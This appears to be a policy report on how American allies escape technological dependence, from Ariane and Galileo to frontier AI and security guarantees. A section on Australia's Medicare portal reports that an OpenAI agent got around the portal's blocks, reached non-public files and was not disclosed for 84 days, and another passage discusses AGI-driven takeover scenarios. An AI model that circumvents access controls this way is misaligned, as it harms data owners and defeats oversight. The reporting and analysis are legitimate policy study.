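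Hubert Curien, who at different times led the French and European space agencies, said that Symphonie helped bring about the decision to build Ariane, Europe's own rocket. His remark appears in Airbus' company history, *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*, and Airbus part-owns the business that builds Ariane. European governments approved Ariane in July 1973, 17 months before the first Symphonie launch, so the restrictions on using the satellites in orbit can't have caused the decision. The years of argument over American launch policy and France's wish for a rocket of its own explain the decision better. France had already built a nuclear force to avoid depending entirely on American protection.

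Ariane first flew in December 1979, about six and a half years after its approval. Development cost roughly 2 billion francs at 1973 prices, and France paid more than 60% of it. By the early 1990s Ariane had most of the world's commercial launch market.

Europe later became dependent on American rockets again, without any American refusal. Advanced Television's *Eumetsat explains Ariane 6 cancellation* (2024) reported that Eumetsat, Europe's weather satellite agency, had moved a satellite from the new Ariane 6 to a SpaceX rocket that year, to the dismay of ESA and the company that sells Ariane launches. Ariane 6 was years late, and Europe's smaller Vega C had failed on its first commercial flight. Dubois's *Vega And Ariane 6 Woes Drive European Space Launch Crisis* compares this shortage with Europe's position when it had to launch Symphonie on an American rocket.

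### Satellite navigation

The American military built GPS, still runs it and lets civilians everywhere use it for free. Until May 2000 it deliberately made the civil signal less accurate, so that an ordinary receiver could be wrong by up to about 100 metres. President Clinton then ended the practice before European governments had agreed to pay for a rival system, removing the most obvious reason to build one.

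But the US government could still switch off the civil GPS signal. In December 2004 President Bush signed a new satellite navigation policy that reportedly led to an order to plan for doing so in certain emergencies (*US to shut down GPS in crisis*, 2004).

By then the United States had been objecting to Galileo, the European alternative to GPS, for three years. On 1 December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, wrote to European defence ministers that it could cause problems for future NATO operations (*US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts*, Space Daily, 2001). The European Commission complained that the US campaign had begun on the eve of a meeting of transport ministers (*Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo*, Times Higher Education). At that meeting, six governments, including Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, opposed releasing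 €450 million to develop the system (Dombey, Financial Times, 2001).

The letter may not have changed any votes, since several of these governments already doubted that Galileo was worth the money. The pressure also gave Galileo's supporters an argument. Jacques Chirac, the French president, warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they abandoned it. The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite* quotes the senior American general, Richard Myers, as replying that the United States objected only on security grounds. The ministers released the money in March 2002, so American opposition delayed the project by a few months at most.

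Even an independent system needed American cooperation. Galileo's frequencies were next to those of GPS, and Washington's help was indispensable for avoiding interference, according to a report carried by European Sources Online. The hardest dispute was over Galileo's encrypted government signal, which Europe planned to overlap with a new American military signal. In a war, the United States could not then have jammed the European signal without also jamming its own. At a meeting in Rome in July 2003, the Italian official Gianfranco Aragona said the dispute wasn't ready for senior politicians and refused to let NATO host the classified talks, according to an American diplomatic cable published by Scoop.

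The EU and the United States settled in June 2004. The EU agreed to keep its signals separate enough from the American military signal, and both sides agreed to make their civil signals compatible. Europe got a system that Washington can't switch off, though the American military can still jam it over a battlefield.

Galileo started its first services in December 2016, about eight years late and almost 15 years after ministers released the money. By then its cost had passed €10 billion, compared with an early estimate of €3.4 billion. Most phones now use both Galileo and GPS, so Europe depends less on GPS but hasn't stopped using it. Most civilian users would notice little if either system failed.

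### Payments

In 2012 SWIFT, the Belgium-based payment messaging system, disconnected Iranian banks under an EU regulation, after pressure from the US Congress. In November 2018 the threat of American sanctions was enough to make it suspend Iranian banks again, even though the EU still supported the nuclear agreement that Donald Trump had abandoned.

France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX in January 2019 so that European companies could trade with Iran without sending money into or out of the country. For example, if a German company sold medicine to an Iranian hospital and an Italian company bought Iranian pistachios, the Italian company would pay the German one in euros, and the hospital would pay the pistachio grower in rials. INSTEX and a partner body in Tehran would match the two payments.

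INSTEX could pay European exporters only as much as European importers owed for Iranian goods. Once Europe stopped buying Iranian oil, importers owed very little. Companies and their banks also worried that Washington would punish even indirect dealings with Iran. INSTEX spared them from sending money to Iran but couldn't protect their business in the United States, which was usually worth much more than their trade with Iran.

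INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of about €500,000 of blood-treatment medicine in March 2020, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*. Its shareholders, by then ten European states, closed it in March 2023. The three founders blamed Iran for obstructing it, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by Germany, France and the United Kingdom (E3) on INSTEX* (2023). An Iranian spokesman replied in the Financial Tribune that the Europeans had never provided any money or long-term credit. Both sides may have been right, but even with Iranian cooperation, Europe would not have imported enough from Iran to offset its exports there.

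### Office software and cloud services

American allies pay much of the International Criminal Court's budget, with Japan the largest contributor. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, over its attempts to prosecute Americans and Israelis. According to JusticeInfo, the Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

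Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped or suspended its services to the court (heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*). Khan could still have lost his account while the court kept its contract, so the dispute is about who decided to cut off his access. Microsoft later asked a British parliamentary committee to correct evidence it had given, and maintained that the court decided which users had access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Even if the court made the decision, Khan lost his email because of American sanctions.

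A few weeks before the report, Smith had promised in Brussels that Microsoft would go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, according to Fortune. That promise does not cover a customer that removes a sanctioned employee's account on its own, because Microsoft then has no such order to contest.

In October 2025 the German press reported that the International Criminal Court would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, a package of free, open-source programs from a company owned by the German state. The court had 1,800 workstations, according to Brussels Signal's *International Criminal Court ditches Microsoft Office ‘to remain autonomous’* (2025). Microsoft said the court remained a customer (Vedomosti's *МУС отказался от ПО Microsoft на фоне риска введения санкций* (2025)). In December, Middle East Eye reported that a deputy prosecutor had told an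 audience the court was still looking for another main cloud provider. The court apparently found it easier to replace its office software than to move its files.

The International Criminal Court's draft budget for 2027 sets aside just over €1 million for replacing American software and €140,000 for advice on the switch, according to Kommersant's *МУС потратит €1 млн на замену программного обеспечения из-за санкций США*. That is about €630 per workstation, not counting earlier spending. By December 2026, less than two years after the first sanctions, the court had reportedly switched from Microsoft's products to open-source software.

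On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* explains that one licence allows most ordinary dealings until 7 April 2027, while another allows email, office software, data storage and cloud services with no end date. In Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*, Peter Harrell of Georgetown University interprets the software licence as an attempt to avoid strengthening the European campaign for digital independence. If he is right, Washington exempted American software companies because European customers might otherwise leave. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft still have about 70% of Europe's cloud market, so the threat is mostly about future customers.

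The ICC has no equivalent of openDesk for banking, and Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* calls this the court's most pressing problem. Diplomats are discussing whether the European Central Bank could handle the court's money. EU law can forbid companies from obeying foreign sanctions, but IO+'s *New U.S. sanctions against the ICC threaten European sovereignty* (2026) doubts that the threat of a European fine would sway banks that could face American fines in the billions.

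European technology suppliers may fear American sanctions too. The Russian trade publication CNews reported in September that ProcoliX, a Dutch cloud company, had declined new contracts with the court, and that 28 companies had asked the Dutch authorities for protection. The report relies on an anonymous diplomat quoted by a Russian state news agency, and the court wants to arrest Russia's president, so the claims need independent confirmation. The fear would be reasonable, because American law allows sanctions on foreigners who give the court technological support.

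### What the successful exits had in common

| Technology | Trigger | Time to a working alternative | Cost | Dependence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite launches | Limits on communications satellites from 1965 | 14 years from the first directive, 6.5 from the decision to build | About 2 billion francs (1973 prices) | Ended for decades, then partly returned |
| Navigation | Degraded civil signal until 2000, and continued military control | Almost 15 years from the release of funds | Over €10 billion | Smaller |
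| Payments with Iran | American sanctions from 2018 | None when INSTEX closed in 2023 | Little public money | Unchanged |
| The ICC's office software | Sanctions on its prosecutor in 2025 | Less than two years | Over €1.1 million budgeted for 2027 | Smaller for software, unchanged for banking |

A refusal gave Europeans a reason to build an alternative, but it didn't determine whether the alternative succeeded. European companies that had to abandon Iran were hurt more directly than anyone using GPS. Yet the channel Europe set up to keep trading with Iran, INSTEX, failed, while its satellite navigation system, Galileo, works. Galileo also got its development money after the Americans had stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal, so the fear of a future refusal can be enough to make allies build their own system.

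The results are better explained by whether allies had an affordable substitute for what Washington controlled. Ariane replaced the American rocket, and openDesk the American software. INSTEX offered a way around bank transfers, but companies needed protection for their American business. No European government could offer that at a reasonable price, which is also why the court can change its software more easily than its bank.

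A coalition's size mattered much less than whether one member would pay when the others hesitated. INSTEX had ten shareholder states and the ICC has 125 members. France wanted the Ariane rocket for its own reasons and paid for most of its development. Galileo had no comparable sponsor, and when its planned private investors withdrew in 2007, the EU had to find the rest of the money itself.

The launch case also suggests that a full guarantee might have kept some allies from leaving. The Europeans told Washington which promise they needed, and the eventual offer was weakest on that point. A full guarantee might not have stopped France, but it would have made it harder to persuade the other governments to share the cost. Similarly, a promise of access to ordinary AI models would do little to stop allies from hedging if it left out the cyber models that foreign security agencies want most.

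### Why frontier AI is harder to replace

Europe could take its time over Ariane and Galileo because the jobs they were meant to do hardly changed during development. A rocket that could put a communications satellite into orbit was still useful in 1979, and satellite positioning was just as valuable in 2016 as in 2008. A frontier model, however, would be useless for its intended work if it arrived eight years late.

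The cost of catching up also rises faster in AI. Galileo's cost roughly tripled in 15 years, which critics treated as a scandal. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of training a leading AI model will rise sixfold between 2026 and 2028. At that rate, it would rise more than 300-fold in the six and a half years that Ariane took. Growth that fast can hardly last so long, but even two years of it would leave a budget that ministers had fixed at the start far too small. France could pay most of Ariane's development cost once and then sell launches for years, while the sponsor of a frontier model would have to keep paying for new models.

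Ariane later ran into the same problem, but more slowly. It competed well while rockets changed little, then lost ground after SpaceX began reusing boosters and launching far more often. European governments had to spend more to keep the independence they had already paid for.

Governments can download open-weight AI models, an advantage they didn't have with these older technologies. For offices that don't need the newest system, replacing an American AI service may therefore be more like the ICC's move to openDesk than like building Ariane. It could take a year or two and cost little.

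The government would still depend on American-designed chips. Washington could refuse to license replacement chips or threaten the data centre's owner with sanctions. A European data centre with American customers might then turn the government away, as ProcoliX reportedly did with the court. A government that wants a dependable fallback should own the computers as well as a copy of the model, and store spare chips.

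## Does it matter whether the company or its government is in control?

A foreign customer can lose a service because the provider withholds it or because the host state tells the provider to. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships in Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore because Elon Musk decided not to activate his company's Starlink satellite service in the area. In 2026 the American company Planet Labs stopped routinely releasing its satellite pictures of the war in Iran at the White House's request. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) cites both cases as warnings to governments that are building foreign AI into their armed forces.

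Gupta adds that a provider could degrade a service without ending it, by slowing its answers, making them less accurate or substituting an older model. If the host state had quietly asked for this, the provider could blame a technical fault. She gives no example of this happening. A customer could watch for it by running the same test questions every week, but would still not know who was responsible for a drop in quality.

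### Is a company less dangerous than a government?

Some researchers worry about much more than a lost service. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, consider what would happen after one organisation built the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. They think the organisation could become a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned it:

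1. Somebody has to decide whose instructions the system ultimately follows. Unless the organisation arranges otherwise, that will be its own governing board.
2. AGI may be able to design better AI, which then designs better AI still. If this "intelligence explosion" is fast enough and lasts long enough, the organisation will have systems far beyond everyone else's.
3. With those systems it could automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other states and stop anyone from catching up.

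MacAskill and Hadshar think that, of the organisations that might build the most advanced AI first, a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world. Its government starts with far more physical power, can watch what the company does, and can take it over by force or threaten to. No higher authority could do that to a government project. Other countries could only threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment in the hope of getting a copy of the model weights. MacAskill and Hadshar call this analysis speculative and hold their policy conclusions weakly.

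They would prefer AGI to be built by a project run by several democratic governments rather than by a company, because a company's AI might obey its chief executive, who could then ignore the board and become a dictator. They also expect that if a company gets close to building AGI, the host state will step in hastily and without involving other countries.

For people outside the host state, that expectation takes away most of the comfort. Suppose the US government would take over nine in ten companies that got this far. Americans' risk of living under a company would fall by 90%, and they could at least vote on who ran the government that replaced it. People in India or Brazil would be just as likely as before to live under somebody they hadn't elected.

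The host government also has to seize the company in time. Officials may not understand what the company has built until its systems are good enough to help it resist, and they have reasons to wait while it is paying taxes and winning military contracts. The power to seize the company becomes less useful the faster the intelligence explosion is, and a slow one is unlikely to produce a world government at all.

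A simple calculation supports the preference for several governments. MacAskill and Hadshar assume, for illustration, a 20% chance that a democracy's leader would try to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders all had to agree and each decided independently, the chance would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. That is too optimistic, since the same crisis or temptation would affect all of them. If each further leader had a 50% chance of going along once the previous ones had, the chance would be 0.2 × 0.5³, or 2.5%. That is still only an eighth of the 20% risk if a single government seized the company.

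### How far Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested whether a provider can resist its own government. In July 2025 Anthropic became the first company with permission to run frontier models on the US government's classified networks. The Pentagon agreed not to use Anthropic's Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 it demanded the right to "all lawful use" instead, and Anthropic refused.

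On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk. No American company had received that label before, according to Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that after the formal decision on 3 March, the Department of War had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and its contractors could no longer use them in defence work. Anthropic's Pentagon contract had been worth $200 million.

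The Pentagon's case is about reliability. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed about whether their contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, and that officials said they couldn't be sure the model would work when they needed it. Fried, of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, adds that terms such as "autonomous weapon" are vague, so a company that interprets them during a crisis has something close to a veto over elected leaders and commanders.

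Anthropic says the government retaliated against it for refusing to drop safeguards the Pentagon had already accepted. Seventeen former national security officials backed the company in an October court filing, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found reasons for it later, and pointed out that the Pentagon was still interested in Anthropic's Mythos model.

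An army has good reason not to depend on a supplier that may refuse a task in wartime. But the Pentagon could have avoided that dependence by ending the contract and buying from a competitor, which it was about to do anyway. It had much less reason to stop its contractors from using Claude for routine work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company under the narrower law, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government under the other law, which covers manipulation of a product by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation under that law, whatever Anthropic's motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to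 stop foreign saboteurs, not an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the rehearing, since it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's ban was still in force then.

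So a provider can refuse its government and survive. The government did not take Anthropic over or force it to retrain Claude, and the company kept other federal customers. But the refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from getting what it wanted, because competition lets the Pentagon switch providers just as a foreign ministry can. OpenAI stepped in within hours, Gupta notes, and by 2 May the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies to put frontier AI on its classified networks.

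The dispute provides even less evidence about whether a provider would protect foreigners. Anthropic's limit on surveillance covered only Americans, although its limit on autonomous weapons might benefit people everywhere. A company can also turn down a customer much more easily than it can defy a legal order. Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's June 2026 order the same evening.

A foreign defence ministry that buys an American model has to worry about refusals, as the Pentagon does, and also about what the Pentagon itself might do. Gupta compares this with India's purchase of French Rafale fighters. France kept the source code for the radar and the mission computer, so India needs French permission to fit its own weapons. The buyer of an American AI model would be in a similar position, and could not realistically expect to win an injunction like the one Anthropic won in an American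 court in March.

### What other states can do to a provider

Foreign governments have little power over the US government, but they have some over companies that want to sell to their citizens. The EU AI Act goes furthest in using this power. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these companies by demanding documents, testing models itself, and requiring them to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

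A provider that breaks the rules or ignores such a demand risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. Models that were already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, which is too short for a full investigation, so any effect on providers so far comes from the threat of a fine. There is some evidence that the threat works, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act in 2025, although Meta refused.

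European regulators have already restricted a foreign provider under older law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy for about four weeks, until it had added the privacy information and age check that the regulator wanted.

Nearly every restriction has this drawback, because a government that bans a model cuts off its own hospitals and companies, much as the host state would by withdrawing it. Providers know this and sometimes withhold products first. In 2024, Meta kept its new image-reading Llama models out of the EU, complaining of unpredictable regulation. The AI Act also gives the Commission no power to make a company keep serving Europe, and it doesn't cover models used only for military purposes. It would not have helped against the June 2026 order.

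Data centres give a government another way to pressure a provider, because it can refuse planning permission, electricity or water. Sowetan's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health database* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships in some of Australia's largest planned data centres, which were still waiting for government clearance. Australia had not used the clearance to pressure them. According to Head Topics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*, it also wants the investment. That makes a threat to block the data centres less believable.

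Controlling a data centre doesn't give a government control of the model inside it. The local government could shut the data centre down or occupy it, but it would struggle to run the service without the provider's engineers and encryption keys. Under the CLOUD Act, American authorities can also compel an American company to hand over data it stores abroad. Data centres can also become targets. Gupta reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the 2026 war.

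Governments can also stop buying. The Pentagon's decision to drop Anthropic is the most forceful use of this tactic against a frontier provider so far. Anthropic lost its largest potential military customer but kept its restrictions, so a boycott by one foreign ministry is unlikely to change much. Several governments buying together would have more influence, particularly over terms a company can easily accept, such as prompt notice when something goes wrong.

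### The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal

Australia found out in 2026 how much it depended on a provider for such notice. On 18 June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, was looking up public spending on medicines when a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, blocked some of its requests. The agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that these contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records, and ministers called the damage minor.

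The agent ran on an unreleased model, so Australia was not a customer for it. The American government had no known part in the incident. In August, OpenAI noticed the break-in while reviewing its models' behaviour after its agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), the message went to a general email inbox that staff checked once a day.

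Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September and said he had complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The same day, his department began reviewing what AI companies should have to report and whether existing offences and penalties were adequate, according to PM&C's *Terms of Reference*. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report break-ins by their agents, and acknowledged that they could currently decide for themselves whether to tell anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

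On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced that it would legislate. Most of what it promised doesn't exist yet:

| Measure | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Security review of outdated government computer systems | Ordered in September |
| Moving the portal's data to a better-protected site | Requested by the responsible minister |
| Duties to report incidents, control security, manage serious risks and allow independent testing | Announced, with a bill planned for 2027 |
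| An AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties | Announced, with a bill planned for 2027 |
| A criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model | Under consideration |

The law firm Piper Alderman says in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the government has not set a start date for the planned rules or decided which companies and models they will cover. OpenAI will probably escape punishment. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

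A duty to report would have shortened the delay by only some weeks, because OpenAI didn't notice the break-in until August. Independent testing might do more if the law covers unreleased models. Australia's plan is promising because it applies to frontier companies that want to operate in the country, not just to the products they sell there. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but it exempts most research and testing before release, so it might not cover a similar break-in by a prototype.

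Regulating the provider may also lead the host state to take the provider's side. Sowetan reports that the Trump administration was already angry about Australia's ban on social media for under-16s and its charges on platforms that carry news. Washington had called another Australian plan, to make technology companies responsible for their users' safety, "censorship". Australia still kept working with the United States after the break-in, and signed Pax Silica's San Francisco declaration five days after announcing the new AI rules.

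### If the company and its government became one

Gupta thinks the American AI industry and military are becoming a single system. She points to the Pentagon's agreements with seven companies, a former director of the National Security Agency on OpenAI's board, and executives from Meta, OpenAI and the defence software company Palantir serving in the army. This is good evidence that the two are cooperating more closely, but it doesn't show that they have merged. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court six months later, and OpenAI publicly objected to the government's limits on who could use GPT-5.6.

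If the company and its government merged completely, other states would lose most of the powers described here. Australia can fine OpenAI or refuse it a data centre, but foreign courts generally can't punish another state's agencies for official acts. If an American government agent had broken into the Medicare portal, Albanese would have had to treat it as a diplomatic incident with the United States, which protects Australia. A government project would also need foreign sales less, and would have no shareholders to object if it lost them. Anthropic, by contrast, had commercial reasons to get foreign access restored in June 2026.

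An ally with a large market has good reason to want the provider to stay separate from its home government, even though separation won't protect the ally if that government is determined to give the provider an order. Middle powers such as India and Brazil have the same interest, and because they aren't US allies, they have even fewer ways to influence Washington directly. China has less reason to care, because it has to assume that in a war the US government would use whatever American companies had built. Separation may not help a small, poor country much either, because a provider could leave its market rather than pay a fine, and would lose few sales by leaving.

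## Can security guarantees make dependence acceptable?

Keeping a company separate from its government doesn't protect foreign customers from a determined host state, so they may want a promise from the host state itself. A security guarantee is a promise to defend another state, or not to use force or coercion against it. Since 1949 the United States has promised to defend dozens of countries, and most of them have never built nuclear weapons. Some researchers hope similar promises could persuade countries to do without their own frontier AI.

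### Three different promises

A country that depends on American AI might want the United States to defend it against attacks that use AI, not to use AI against it, and to keep its access open. A government can promise any of these without the others. In June 2026, the European members of NATO lost access to Anthropic's newest models but kept their American defence guarantee.

Two governments agreeing on a promise of defence would have to define which attacks it covers. Shutting down a country's hospitals is clearly more serious than copying its tax records, but they would need to settle in advance how serious an attack must be and who decides which state was responsible. They would also have to specify the help, such as the strongest defensive models, the computing power to run them and engineers to install them within hours. NATO leaders agreed in 2014 that a cyber attack could trigger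 Article 5, the alliance's mutual defence clause, but the clause only requires each member to take the action it "deems necessary". A victim would notice quickly if no help came, but by then it would be too late to find another protector. Joint exercises could reveal some failures earlier.

A promise not to use AI against a partner would have to cover spying and sabotage as well as military force. An American agency could read what foreign officials type into American models, plant flaws in the software those models write, or use AI to break into a ministry's network. The victim might never find out. In October 2013, German journalists reported that American intelligence had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, apparently for years. Germany then asked for an agreement that the two countries would not spy on each other, and the United States refused. Since the United States refused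 a close ally even then, other countries have little chance of getting such a promise for AI.

An access guarantee would need the most detail. It would have to specify which models it covers, how soon after their American release partners get them, how much computing power comes with them, and on what grounds and with how much notice the host may suspend access. Customers notice a complete cut-off within minutes and can detect a worse service by testing it regularly, but they can't tell whether the provider is quietly keeping a better model for American agencies. A good guarantee would therefore also require the host to tell partners about unreleased models.

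### What nuclear allies accepted

Extended deterrence means threatening to retaliate for an attack on another country. During the Cold War, the United States warned the Soviet Union that it might answer an attack on West Germany or Japan with nuclear weapons. The threat was easy to believe while Soviet forces could barely reach American cities. But in 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could cross an ocean, and from then on defending an ally could expose American cities to nuclear attack. In 1961 French president Charles de Gaulle asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris.

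A security guarantee can deter an enemy without reassuring the ally it protects. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the late 1960s, later estimated that a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that it took a 95% chance to reassure the Europeans.

Allies would have a different reason to doubt an American promise to defend them against AI, since sending them a defensive model doesn't by itself put American cities at risk. An attacker can hit hospitals in ten countries on the same day, and the American government would then have to divide scarce engineers and computing power between its own hospitals and everyone else's. Even with no attack under way, White House officials opposed wider access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, partly because they thought the company was short of computing power.

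**France** decided to build its own nuclear weapons. Dependence on Washington looked more dangerous after American pressure forced France to abandon its invasion of Egypt in 1956, and it tested its first bomb in February 1960. In 1966 de Gaulle withdrew French forces from NATO's integrated command and told allied troops to leave the country. But France stayed in the alliance, and any American defence of West Germany would have protected it too, so it could act on its doubts about the American guarantee without losing that protection.

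**West Germany** had more to fear, since the fighting would have started there. But it had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, as part of the settlement that ended the allied occupation and brought it into NATO. A German bomb would also have alarmed its allies as well as its enemies. The United States instead reassured it by stationing roughly a quarter of a million soldiers in the country and keeping nuclear weapons there that German aircraft could carry but only Americans could release.

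In December 1966 NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group, after years of failing to agree on a jointly crewed fleet of nuclear-armed ships. West Germany got a permanent seat. Allied defence ministers used the group to learn about American weapons and plans and to discuss when NATO should use them. British and German officials helped draft the guidelines for first use of short-range nuclear weapons that the ministers agreed on in 1969. The ministers had no veto, and an American president could still have acted without asking them, but they had gained information and a chance to object before a crisis. West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, though a change of government in Bonn mattered at least as much as the new group.

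An equivalent group for AI could let allied ministers see what unreleased models can do and agree on when Washington may suspend foreign access. Its members would be harder to satisfy with a purely advisory role. No president ever had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons in Europe, so the allies never found out how much their advice counted. But American officials decide on access to AI several times a year, and an ally would soon know if they were ignoring its advice.

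South Korea had a defence treaty with the United States and hosted tens of thousands of American soldiers. In 1971 President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 of them over the South Korean government's objections. President Park Chung-hee started a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. When American officials discovered the programme, they threatened to withhold finance for a power reactor and to reconsider the whole security relationship. Park gave up the plant in January 1976. South Korean interest in a bomb revived when President Carter planned to withdraw the remaining American ground troops, a plan he suspended in 1979.

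The American guarantee to South Korea was meant to make a South Korean nuclear bomb unnecessary. When the guarantee was no longer enough to do that, the United States threatened to withdraw it, which worked because Park thought he couldn't do without it. France had much less to lose if the United States withdrew its protection. If a group of allies tried to build a frontier model together today, Washington could threaten Japan and South Korea in the same way. They might give in, but that would show how much they need American troops, not whether they are content to depend on American AI.

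### The assurances Ukraine received

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory, although Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 to respect its borders, not to attack it and not to use economic pressure to control it. They also promised to ask the UN Security Council to help if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult one another if a dispute arose. None of them promised to defend Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" to distinguish these promises from the guarantees that NATO members have.

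Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Everyone could see that it had broken its promise, but this didn't help Ukraine much. Vladimir Putin argued in March 2014 that Ukraine's revolution might have created a new state, to which Russia owed nothing. Russia stayed away when Ukraine asked for the promised consultations, and it could veto action by the Security Council. The United States and Britain had done what they had agreed to do.

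A promise not to use AI against a partner has the same weakness if only the state that made it can enforce it. Promises not to use economic pressure are also easy to evade. Russia cut off Ukraine's gas in 2006 and 2009 and called both cases disputes about unpaid bills. A deliberate slowdown of an AI service would be just as easy to disguise.

Ukraine might never have gained full control of the Soviet warheads on its territory, so it may have given up less than many people now assume. But it sent all of them to Russia by 1996 and couldn't get them back. A country that agrees to stop training frontier models could protect itself better than Ukraine did by using its engineers and data centres to train smaller models, so that it can start again if the host breaks its promises.

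### Guarantees designed for AI

A large enough lead in AI might let one state disarm even nuclear-armed rivals, which gives those rivals a reason to attack first. In *Part III* of a series on AI chips that can prove how their owners use them, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider two kinds of promise that might prevent such an attack.

With a sovereignty guarantee, the leading state keeps its lead but promises not to threaten others with it. It could promise not to develop anything that would make other states' nuclear weapons useless, such as a near-perfect missile defence. This would reassure China, as well as Germany and Japan, which rely on American nuclear weapons, but it would do nothing for Brazil. A broader version would rule out any powerful new offensive weapon. For example, Aarne and Petrie suggest drones whose AI verifiably refuses to take part in an attack, though they call this one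 of their most speculative ideas. The hardest part would be proving that nobody is working on a weapon that outsiders haven't thought of. In the long run, inspectors would have to monitor a country's entire research system.

With a balance-of-power guarantee, the leading state promises not to get too far ahead. There are several ways to do this:

- States could cap the size of models, the data or the computation that goes into training them. This is relatively easy to check, but better algorithms would keep making models stronger, and a state with more computers could use them to find such algorithms faster.
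- They could cap what models are able to do. This deals with the problem more directly, but it requires tests that a determined developer can't cheat.
- The leading state could share its best models with the others, possibly at a market price.
- Each bloc could have the power to switch off much of the others' AI computing. Lagging states would rarely use this power, but it would give them something to bargain with.
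- States could limit their armed forces to about their current size, for example by agreeing not to build huge fleets of drones.

Sharing is the most relevant of these to American allies. Aarne and Petrie describe a form in which the partner runs the model privately on its own chips but can't copy the weights or remove the safeguards, and the leader can't later withdraw the model. A Japanese ministry with such a copy of Mythos 5 could have kept using it on the evening of 12 June 2026. But the copy would be out of date within months unless the guarantee also covered later models.

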